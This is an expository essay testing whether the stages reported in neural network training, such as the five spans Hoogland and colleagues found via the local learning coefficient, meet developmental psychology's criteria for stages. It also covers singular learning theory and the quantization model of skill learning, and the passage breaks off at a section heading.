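# Do the stages found in neural network training meet psychology's criteria for stages?

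## What psychologists require of a stage, and what is divided in training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers slightly, over and over, until the program performs its task well. Researchers who follow a network through training often report that it develops in stages. In developmental psychology, Jean Piaget and his successors also described the growth of children's thinking in stages, and a long argument followed about what criteria a change in a child must meet to count as a new stage. The same criteria can be used to test the stages reported in networks.

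In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, with about three million adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in a document. They divided its training into five consecutive spans. The model learned which word tends to follow which in the first span and common phrases in the second. Over the third and fourth, it formed a mechanism for continuing a passage the way a similar passage had continued earlier in the same document. The team found no significant change in the fifth span. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same five-part division and also leaves the main developments of the fifth span undetermined.

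To a developmental psychologist, a stage is a span of development that has its own organisation, differs in kind from the spans before and after it, and is separated from them by transitions. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into five spans by a stated rule, placing each boundary where a geometric measure of the network, the local learning coefficient, briefly stopped rising or falling. This rule produces a segmentation, but the spans must also meet the psychologist's criteria to count as stages.

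Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, quotes Piaget as writing that stages, where they exist, cannot be "subjective cuts" that a researcher makes in a continuous development. Piaget compared stages to the classifications of botany and zoology, which are tools for analysis but are supposed to follow divisions in nature. His own practice was looser. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment*, notes that Piaget mostly described three or four stages, occasionally five or six, and sometimes mixed the schemes within one work. The language model's fifth span is the hardest to call a stage by Piaget's stated standard, because it has a beginning but no one has yet described an organisation specific to it.

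Psychologists tested neural networks for stages long before large language models existed. *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, 1996) repeated earlier simulations in which a network learned to solve balance-scale problems, a common task in research on children. It applied tests from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden transitions, and found no evidence that the network's performance moved from one stage to another.

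### The criteria and the children behind them

In the four-stage version of Piaget's theory, an infant begins in a sensorimotor stage, dealing with the world through action and perception. A preoperational stage covers the preschool years. The concrete-operational stage begins at about six or seven and brings systematic reasoning about objects and events. The formal-operational stage begins at ten to twelve and brings hypothetical reasoning. In a 1971 article, the American psychologist John Flavell examined what someone who holds such a theory is committed to, and discussed four properties: structures, qualitative change, abruptness and concurrence.

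He used "structures" to mean that the skills of a stage form an organised whole and do not merely appear at the same age. Piaget held, for instance, that a child's understanding of number grows out of two other abilities, sorting things into classes and arranging them in order. The ages at which children acquire these skills fit this claim badly. According to Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, most children know by six or seven that spreading out a row of chips does not change their number. But children do not fully grasp how a class contains its subclasses until nine or ten, and a younger child who sees six roses and four tulips will say that there are more roses than flowers.

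A qualitative change is a change in the kind of thinking a child does, rather than in how much or how well the child thinks. *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (Fischer and Bullock, 1984) gives an example from pretend play, in which a child comes to understand that the role of a doctor involves a patient. Learning the names of more professions would not be a qualitative change. Fischer and Bullock also caution that learning to add changes behaviour qualitatively, but that this alone hardly amounts to a new stage. The same caution matters for networks.

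A transition is abrupt if it is short relative to the periods around it. Bärbel Inhelder, Piaget's collaborator, suggested that concrete-operational skills are absent before five or six, that children then acquire them rapidly, and that nearly all are in place by eight. But Brainerd reviewed the evidence and found that some of these skills, such as putting objects in order of size, are already present in the preschool years, while others appear gradually through elementary school and a few arrive only when the next stage should have begun. Part of the difficulty was defining a real jump. Van Der Maas and Molenaar, in *Stagewise cognitive development*, later took a set of signs from catastrophe theory, including spurts in development and test scores that cluster around two values with few in between.

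Concurrence means that the behaviours of one stage change together. In the classic test, the experimenter reshapes one of two equal balls of clay and asks the child whether the two still match in amount, weight and volume. In Piaget's theory, a single mental structure is enough for all three answers, so a child who has it should get all three right. But children systematically master amount first, weight later and volume last. Piaget called this kind of lag horizontal *décalage*. As Winstanley explains, it was an anomaly for the theory of stages, although Piaget later gave it a part in his account of how thinking grows.

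Flavell himself doubted how well children meet these conditions. Brainerd cites him among the reviewers who found development smooth and gradual across a stage's age range. On concurrence, Flavell's *On Cognitive Development* (1982) observed that many concepts and skills may develop independently, and that children differ in aptitude and experience from one area to another. But he also thought a child's limited capacity to process information may keep any one skill from getting too far ahead of the others. He still believed general stages might be more visible "if only we knew how and where to look". Toomela's *Stages of Mental Development* (2000) took this remark as the starting point for a new definition of stages.

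Piaget's programme had five criteria for stages, and many writers have treated invariant sequence as the decisive one. Age is not part of the definition. Piaget wrote that children in New Guinea may arrive at the ideas of Euclidean geometry, such as distance, much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but what matters is that in both places those ideas come after topological ones, such as whether one thing is inside another.

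The criterion of cognitive structure requires each stage to have its own mental structure. In Piaget's snail problem, for example, a snail shell sits on a strip of cardboard, and both can move towards or away from a line on the table. Four operations are possible: change nothing, reverse the snail's movement, reverse the cardboard's movement, or reverse both. A child of eight understands each pair of opposite movements but cannot combine them to work out where the snail ends up. Adolescents can, and Piaget credited them with a mental structure made up of these four operations.

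Integration requires each later stage to contain the earlier one. On Piaget's account, a child's knowledge that reshaping clay doesn't change its amount rests on the infant's discovery that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Consolidation requires each stage to complete one achievement while preparing for another. A preschool child who sees that reshaped clay is still the same clay is getting ready to see that its amount is also the same. Equilibration, the vaguest of the five, treats development as a series of balanced states, each more stable than the last. Piaget never specified what we should observe as a result, but Brainerd takes it to imply bursts of new skills separated by periods with few new ones. For example, a child might gain many concrete-operational skills at about age six, then few new ones for some years.

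That makes nine criteria on two lists, but fewer separate tests. Structures and cognitive structure come to much the same demand. Brainerd argues that integration and consolidation, once turned into predictions, predict only a fixed order of acquisition, and the testable part of equilibration is a claim about abruptness. Five criteria remain, and each corresponds to something that a researcher can measure in a network:

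- **Qualitative change:** the kind of computation or strategy changes, and not only how well or how often the network carries it out.
- **Abruptness:** the transition is short relative to the periods around it.
- **Concurrence:** the several behaviours or structures assigned to one stage change at the same time.
- **Structural coherence:** the parts of a stage form one whole, so that they change together because they depend on one another.
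- **Invariant order:** the stages come in the same sequence in every case. This one needs care, because a test can force the order when the later task contains the earlier one.

Children meet these criteria poorly. Gelman and Baillargeon saw little evidence for major stages of the kind Piaget proposed, and Fischer and Bullock concluded that children do not develop in stages "as traditionally defined". Children change gradually, at rates that differ between domains, and the pattern varies from child to child. Fischer and Bullock still found weaker signs of stages: orderly sequences within a domain, new kinds of behaviour, and times when change seems to speed up across many domains at once. A network that fully met all five criteria would therefore be more stage-like than children are. Since development can be stage-like in some respects and not in others, the criteria are best applied one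 at a time.

### What changes when a network trains

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

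Training lowers this average by gradient steps. At each step the training program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, and then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. In the simplest version,

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇ℓ(*w*ₜ),

where *w*ₜ is the full list of parameters after *t* steps, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula mentions stages. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The formula also makes each step small, so a change that looks sudden on a chart of the whole run may still have taken hundreds or thousands of steps. In a network, as in a child, abruptness is a matter of proportion.

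Researchers usually study a run through its checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals. If an ability is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, they cannot tell from the checkpoints how quickly it developed in between. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, which may include the starting values of the parameters, the order of the training data, or both. Runs that differ only in their seeds are the field's closest equivalent to a group of children with the same upbringing. Hoogland and colleagues report similar stages for other seeds, but stress that these stages apply to the models they trained and may not be universal.

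Their language model is a transformer, the standard design for such models. A transformer processes text in layers, each of which takes in the results of the layers before it and adds its own. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel. For each position in the text, an attention head calculates how much weight to give each earlier position, then uses those weights to bring information forward. Most transformers have other components between the attention layers, but Hoogland and colleagues left these out and used only two layers of heads, because earlier work had shown that a model this simple already forms interesting structures.

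The best known of these structures is the induction head. Suppose a document mentions "Marta Quill" and, some lines later, "Marta" again. "Quill" is then an excellent guess for the next token, although the name is too rare for the model to have memorised. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Quill" carries the information "preceded by Marta". At the second "Marta", an induction head in the second layer uses this record to attend to "Quill" and raises its probability as the next token. The induction head can't do this without the previous-token head. Together they give the model a form of in-context learning, which means using the earlier part of a text to better predict the rest, without changing the parameters.

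Researchers can follow such a development through the model's behaviour or its structure. Behavioural measures use only the model's outputs. One is the loss, and another is the bigram score, which compares the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the data. Around the end of the first span, this score came within 0.3 of its lowest possible value, which is the evidence that the model had by then learned to predict from the current token alone. Structural measures look at the parameters or the internal calculations, for example at how much weight a head gives to the previous token. Some tests combine the two by disabling a component and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Hoogland and colleagues used this method to find that information about the position of tokens became important during the second span.

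| Span | Gradient steps | Main change found | Seen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone | Behaviour |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Prediction of common three- and four-token sequences; use of token positions | Behaviour and structure |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form | Structure |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears | Behaviour and structure |
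| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found | – |

The two kinds of measure can give different dates. The heads that would later become previous-token and induction heads began working through shared channels during LM2, before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns changed measurably. On a structural measure, the mechanism of LM3 and LM4 was already forming one span early. Psychologists seldom had such evidence. Piaget's research recorded changes in behaviour, and Brainerd's main complaint was that it offered no way to measure the causes of a stage separately from the behaviour they were supposed to explain. Researchers can inspect a neural network's internals at any checkpoint.

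The findings so far support at least three views of training. The first is that a run passes through a few real stages, each with its own organisation, and that a good measure can locate the boundaries between them. The second is that training consists of many small transitions, each confined to a particular skill or component, and that averaging over them produces a smooth curve. The third is that change is continuous throughout, and that stages are only a convenient way of describing it.

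## The case that training has a few real stages

Most of the support for a few real stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. A statistical model is singular, roughly, when many different settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour, and neural networks are an extreme case. A great many parameter settings produce some of the solutions a network could learn, while other solutions require quite precise values. Researchers in this tradition argue that a learner with little data settles on a solution that many settings produce, and that as data accumulate it jumps to solutions that require more precise values but fit better.

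In *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a post accompanying their paper, Hoogland and colleagues proposed that in-context learning emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages", and that researchers can find these stages by probing the geometry of the loss, whatever the model or data. Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues likewise wrote in *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers* that language model training breaks down into discrete developmental stages. If they are right, a boundary between stages is something researchers discover in a network, as Piaget wanted it to be in a child.

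### How much room a solution has

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures this room. Take a parameter setting *w*₀ where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε. Together they fill some volume *V*(ε) in the space of parameters. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows the law

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

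The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant *c* does not affect how fast the volume shrinks. The multiplicity *m*, a whole number, has only a minor effect, and when *m* is 1 the logarithm drops out.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example with two parameters, *u* and *v*, and a loss of (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings with a loss of at most ε form a strip along the line *u* = −*v*. The width of the strip is proportional to √ε, or ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is instead *u*² + *v*², the settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. Both models have two parameters, but the first loss depends only on their sum.

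In simple cases like these, one can find the LLC by counting directions. Each direction in which the loss rises as a square adds ½, each in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and each in which it does not change adds nothing. If the loss rose as a square in every direction, a model with *d* parameters would have an LLC of *d*/2, or about 1.7 million for the small language model. Singular models have lower values. The loss *u*²*v*² is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. Its λ is again ½, but its multiplicity *m* is 2, so the region of low loss is somewhat larger than a strip.

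The loss 100*u*² + 100*v*² describes a much steeper bowl than *u*² + *v*² but has the same LLC, because steepness changes the size of the disc and not the rate at which it shrinks. Picturing a low LLC as a wide valley is therefore misleading. The definition also depends on how far "nearby" extends, a choice of scale that *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes explicit.

The LLC can also be read as a measure of how compressible a network is. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) considered how coarsely one can round a network's parameters before its loss rises by ε. They argue that the number of bits needed per parameter grows as (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/ε), where λ is the LLC and *d* is the number of parameters. A network with a low LLC tolerates coarse rounding, which suggests that its parameters hold relatively little information about the data. This is why researchers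 treat the LLC as a measure of complexity, and why a change in it might indicate that a network has begun to compute something different.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that samples the neighbourhood of a checkpoint instead:

1. Start at the checkpoint's parameters, *w*₀, and record the loss there.
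2. Take a small step that combines a push towards lower loss on a random batch of data, a pull back towards *w*₀, and a random nudge.
3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss as you go.
4. Average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at *w*₀, and multiply by *n*β, where *n* is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the loss counts against the random nudges.

The more room a neighbourhood has, the farther the walk can move before the loss rises much. Multiplying the average rise by *n*β gives an estimate of λ. If we ignore the pull, the walk visits each setting with excess loss *K* at a rate proportional to e^(−*n*β*K*), and the volume law implies that the volume of settings near that loss is roughly proportional to *K*^(λ−1). Multiplying the two gives a distribution whose average excess loss is λ/(*n*β).

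Theorists can calculate the true LLC for a few kinds of network, so researchers can check the estimator's accuracy on them. The main case is the deep linear network, which has many layers but can only compute a linear function. Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to such networks with up to 100 million parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues report that it can be accurate on them. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes ways to generate parameter settings whose LLC follows from a formula, so that researchers can test how accurately different samplers estimate it.

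Transformers have no such known values to check the estimates against. A checkpoint from the middle of training also usually fails one of the definition's conditions because it is not at a local minimum, so the walk might move downhill away from it. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates stay stable if the pull towards *w*₀ is strong enough, but they consider it an open problem why the method works at such checkpoints.

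### Why learning should proceed in jumps

The theoretical argument for stages concerns a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and revises these probabilities as examples arrive. After *n* examples, the probability of a setting *w* is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−*nL*(*w*)), where *L* is the average loss.

How much probability ends up in the neighbourhood of a given solution? Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/*n* lose nearly all their weight, so the volume that matters is *V*(1/*n*), which is roughly proportional to *n*^(−λ). The total weight of the neighbourhood is therefore about e^(−*nL*) · *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives a quantity that statisticians call the free energy:

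*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*.

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy holds most of the probability. The first term of the free energy is a penalty for fitting the data badly, which grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second is a penalty for complexity, which grows much more slowly. Urdshals and colleagues arrive at the same sum by asking how long a message must be to transmit the data. The sender first describes a solution, which adds about λ log *n* to the message's length, and then uses it to encode the data, which adds *nL*. A complex solution needs a longer description, so it shortens the whole message only if there is enough data to send.

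Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's and an LLC 5 higher. B has the lower free energy when 0.01*n* is greater than 5 log *n*, which happens above about *n* = 4,170. With 1,000 examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 units relative to A's, but its complexity raises it by 34.5, so A is about 45 billion times as probable. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 100 and the complexity raises it by 46, so B has practically all the probability.

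The changeover from A to B is short. If the formula were exact, the odds would be about twenty to one for A at 3,830 examples and twenty to one for B at 4,510. A third solution, C, with a loss another 0.001 lower and an LLC another 5 higher, would overtake B only at about 54,500 examples. The learner would therefore stay with B for a long time, with a brief transition at either end.

This is why singular learning theorists expect stages, and the periods in the example do resemble the stages psychologists had in mind. Each period has its own solution, the transitions are short, and complexity rises from one period to the next. But the example has only three solutions, with crossings far apart. The free energy formula explains how a few stages could arise, but it doesn't guarantee that there are few, because a network with hundreds of available solutions and crossings close together would follow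 something close to a smooth curve.

This learner also differs from a real network in that it uses Bayesian inference, while a real network is trained by gradient steps. Gradient training moves one parameter setting along a path, so it has no distribution over solutions that could shift from one to another, and the path may not reach a better solution even if one exists. Researchers apply the argument to gradient training by analogy, with gradient steps in place of examples. Urdshals and colleagues say that the Bayesian side has a mature theory, while the evidence for gradient training is empirical. That evidence includes work on a toy model whose transitions researchers have followed in both settings.

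### Ten spans in two networks

The most detailed evidence of this sort comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who followed two transformers. One was the language model of about three million parameters, which they trained for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps and used those from every hundredth step for most of their analysis. Each LLC estimate used 20 separate walks of 200 steps, and the estimates for the whole run took around 200 hours on one graphics processor.

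The other network was much smaller, with 51,717 parameters, and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input, a simple form of in-context learning. Each exercise has four hidden weights and up to eight rounds. In each round, the network receives four random numbers, predicts their weighted sum, and then receives the answer with some noise added. The weights change with every exercise, so the network cannot memorise them and must work them out from the earlier rounds. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

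The team divided both runs by the same rule. They fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a boundary wherever the slope reached zero or, at some points, came close enough. The LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on, and the logarithm compensates for this. Once a researcher has chosen the smoothing and the thresholds, a program can place the boundaries without further judgement.

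The Bayesian argument motivates the rule. The LLC should stay level while one solution dominates and move when another takes over, so a plateau would mark a time when the network has more or less settled. Hoogland and colleagues, however, use "stage" for the stretch between two plateaus, when the network is changing. A psychologist would be more likely to call that stretch a transition and to look for the stage at the plateau.

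| Span | Gradient steps | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions; learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form; LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier rounds |
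| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the earlier rounds; some attention patterns become fixed |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many scaling weights shrink to zero; LLC falls |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse still on large inputs; the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers; LLC falls |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None |

The boundary at step 900 is the clearest in the language model. Setting the model's position parameters to zero made almost no difference to the loss anywhere in the text before that step, but made the predictions worse afterwards. The position parameters also became more orderly during LM2. By step 6,400, 94% of their variation lay along a single direction, so the positions formed roughly a line. This would make it easier for an attention head to pick out the last few tokens.

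The team tracked the later spans with tests on random token sequences, where the model could not rely on familiar phrases. On these tests, two previous-token heads in the first layer grew stronger over LM3 and LM4, and two induction heads in the second layer did so during LM4. The team measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, and this difference became more negative over the same period. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" once it had already appeared.

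The evidence for LR1 in the regression network is that its predictions shrank towards zero. Zero is the best prediction for a network that does not use the earlier rounds, because the hidden weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The predictions came closest to zero slightly after LR1 ended. In-context learning then appeared during the first half of LR2, but when the network first improved on the early rounds of an exercise, it temporarily got worse on the later ones.

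In LR3 and LR4, the network kept improving on typical exercises but lost accuracy on inputs much larger than usual. Meanwhile, many of the weights that scale its internal signals went to zero, even though nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded small weights. The shrinking was first and strongest just before the output, where eventually only a handful of channels contributed to the prediction.

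#### When the LLC falls

The LLC falls in three of the ten spans, LM3, LR3 and LR4. The fall in the regression network has a plausible explanation. When the weight that scales a channel is zero, the parameters that read from that channel no longer affect the output, so they can take any value and stop contributing to the LLC. But this argument is exact only when the weight is zero, and the actual weights were just small. The researchers also don't know whether this explains the whole fall. For LM3, they suggest only that the fall may have something to do with interaction between heads.

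The falls are also hard to explain with the theory. A Bayesian learner would favour the simpler of two solutions with the same loss from the start, because its lower LLC gives it lower free energy. The theory therefore accounts for the direction of the move, but not for why the network visited the more complex solution first. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation of the falls as an open problem. However, the falls also show that the LLC measures more than elapsed training time, which would be hard to tell if it only ever rose.

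#### Comparisons and repeated runs

Simpler measures did not clearly show all of the same boundaries. In the language model, the loss does not show them clearly, though in the regression network the first two are visible in the loss. Two standard measures of the loss's curvature, which the team also tried on the regression network, revealed only one of its four boundaries. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and after about step 120,000, the curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The team's explanation is that the steepest directions dominate the curvature measures, while the LLC also responds to directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

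The team repeated both experiments with five seeds, changing the starting parameters and the order of the batches. All five language models showed LM1 to LM4, but in three of them LM5 divided further, into two additional spans. All five regression networks showed the same five spans, with very little variation. This is good evidence that the early boundaries are not accidents of a single run. The extra divisions also make LM5 look less like a stage, because the rule does not divide that part of training the same way each time. The estimates are noisy so late in the run, and the team drew no conclusions from these divisions.

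A further experiment, with a one-layer language model, is harder to interpret. At step 900 this model, like the two-layer one, had learned which token follows which and started to use positions. But the rule based on the LLC counted two spans of training before that step in the one-layer model and only one in the two-layer model. In the second of those two spans, from step 400 to step 900, the LLC dropped, and the researchers did not look closely into why.

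#### What the researchers claim

Hoogland and colleagues made their claims more careful over time. The final version of their paper is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but an earlier title had "Drives" instead of "and". Degeneracy is the theorists' word for the freedom that a low LLC indicates. In the final abstract, they report that training divides into "distinct periods of change" in degeneracy, and they call the match between those periods and changes in the network "suggestive evidence" of a link. They say only that the two roughly coincide, and have not shown that either causes the other.

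They also do not claim to have found every development. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to appear between plateaus of their own. In more detailed tests on the regression network, they found hints of further substages within LR2 and LR3. They present the two networks only as case studies. Training could still have a few real stages, but they would be only the largest steps in a process that also has smaller ones.

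### Larger models

Both of these networks are tiny by current standards. Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on one high-end processor.

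To test the link between the LLC and compression, they rounded each model's parameters to a limited set of values and looked for the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values. Over much of training the relation was nearly linear, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation among the checkpoints they included in the fit. This is some evidence that LLC estimates are meaningful in large models, but both quantities rise during training, which alone would produce some correlation.

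Urdshals and colleagues also found that the LLC rose smoothly with training in the models above 70 million parameters, though not in the three smallest models. The plateau rule is hard to apply to a smooth rise, and so far the larger Pythia models do not show the pattern that Hoogland and colleagues found. But Urdshals and colleagues were not looking for stages, and their checkpoints run from step 2,000 to step 90,000. In the small language model the first boundary came at step 900, so a similar one in Pythia could have passed before their first measurement.

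Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of the loss separately for each of 144 components, including attention heads, of the billion-parameter Pythia model at all 154 of its public checkpoints. They also question how the usual estimator behaves at that size. They note that researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models.

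## The case that training is many small transitions hidden by averaging

The LLC rises smoothly in the larger Pythia models, but those models may still have learned through many sudden transitions. Suppose thirty children each learn to ride a bicycle in a single afternoon, but on different afternoons over a summer. The share who can ride rises fairly smoothly, although no child learned gradually. A curve that summarizes a whole network could be smooth for the same reason. Researchers who take this view think transitions are real and far more numerous than a division into five spans suggests. But they think each one changes a single skill, such as carrying a digit in addition, and leaves most of what the network can do unchanged.

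### Skills in order of usefulness

The idea in its current form comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain how the average loss of large models can fall smoothly and predictably as the models grow or train on more data, while some abilities appear abruptly. They proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta, after the packets of energy in physics. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill.

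According to their quantization hypothesis, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The hypothesis also specifies how quickly usefulness declines along this sequence. If *p*ₖ is the share of examples that need the *k*th quantum, then

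*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After the network has learned the first *n* quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly *n*^−α. With α at 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta removes about 60% of the remaining excess loss. A long series of jumps therefore adds up to the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe.

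Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which three. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples, the tenth about 1.4% and the hundredth about 0.05%.

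On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. How much each drop lowers the average depends on how common the subtask is. Learning the most common subtask removes a third of the total loss, which is easily visible on a chart, but learning the hundredth most common removes only about 1/1,800 of it. On this account, the first developments in training may look like general stages only because they involve skills needed for a large share of predictions.

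Michaud and colleagues expected from their theory that a subtask half as common would take twice as long to learn, but it took only about 1.75 times as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes that skills are discrete, but notes that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It proposes other models of when each skill is learned.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging can hide by training a network on 64 similar tasks, each involving two bits. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and when the network learned it.

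These experiments show that a smooth average can hide sudden learning. But the researchers built the tasks out of separate skills, so the results don't show that averages usually hide it.

### Predictions that need several skills

Natural text has no markers that assign each word to a subtask. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens of text. The loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. To predict the word after "Ana is nine and her brother is two years older, so he is", a model might need grammar, a way of tracking who is who, and arithmetic.

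This distinction makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If the loss on a token drops sharply, the token is monogenic, and if it declines gradually, the token is polygenic, so either result fits. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete, and conceded that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They added that even the sharp drops could be noise, since they did not have several seeds for each model size. They also compared finished models, and a drop in loss from one model size to the next is not the same as a drop during training.

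It would help to identify quanta without relying on the shape of the loss curve. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction, assuming that tokens with similar gradients rely on the same part of the network. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, and the measured value was −1.24. But when the team applied the method to the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave −1.1. That error is about twice the gap between the predicted and measured values on real text, so the rough agreement there is weak evidence for the theory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the quanta found this way often do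 not correspond to skills that people can interpret.

The theory makes a sharper prediction about polygenic examples when researchers know the component skills. The loss should fall in steps, one for each component. Minniti and colleagues tested this with 32 tasks, each of which combined its own odd-or-even question with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 if both results were odd and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only the task's own question can predict the answer when that result is even, which is half the time, but can do no better than chance when it is odd. If a 50/50 prediction counts as one bit of loss, the network's average loss should be half a bit. On the task that the team singled out, the loss paused close to half a bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared question.

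Something similar can happen in a language model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and saw its loss drop steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. This apparently single event had two parts. Some attention heads first began to link words to their grammatical neighbours, such as a verb to its object, and then the model's score on a grammar test rose. The two changes came in the same order for all three random seeds.

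### Separating the loss by direction

In ordinary text, nobody knows the component skills beforehand. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced a method for finding them called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA). Looking at each token separately undoes the averaging over examples, but a polygenic token still has a smooth loss curve. POLCA therefore also splits each token's curve by the direction in which the parameters were moving. This assumes that learning a skill moves the parameters in a direction characteristic of that skill.

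The procedure works as follows:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen. Afterwards, drop any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, because movement there is probably oscillation and not learning.
2. For each token and each direction, calculate how much of the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints came from movement in that direction.
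3. Add these amounts up over the run, which gives one curve for every pair of token and direction.
4. For each direction separately, group tokens whose curves have similar shapes. Leave out tokens whose loss rose along that direction and tokens that fit no group.
5. Find the date of the breakthrough in each curve.

The main part of the calculation in step 2 is

(*b* · ∇ℓₓ(*w*ₜ)) × (*b* · (*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ)),

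where *b* is the direction and ℓₓ is the loss on token *x*. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along *b*, and the second is the distance the parameters moved along *b*. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of movement and the parameters moved by −0.01, the direction gets credit for lowering the loss by 0.02. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice. Because the grouping is separate for each direction, a token that needs three skills can belong to three groups.

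For the date, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a formula that also appears in the BERT study. It selects the time *t* with the largest value of

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is the curve and Δ a fixed number of steps. The formula compares the change just after *t* with the change just before it. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average date of its members falls in the part of training where the overall loss has already levelled off.

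### Addition and English

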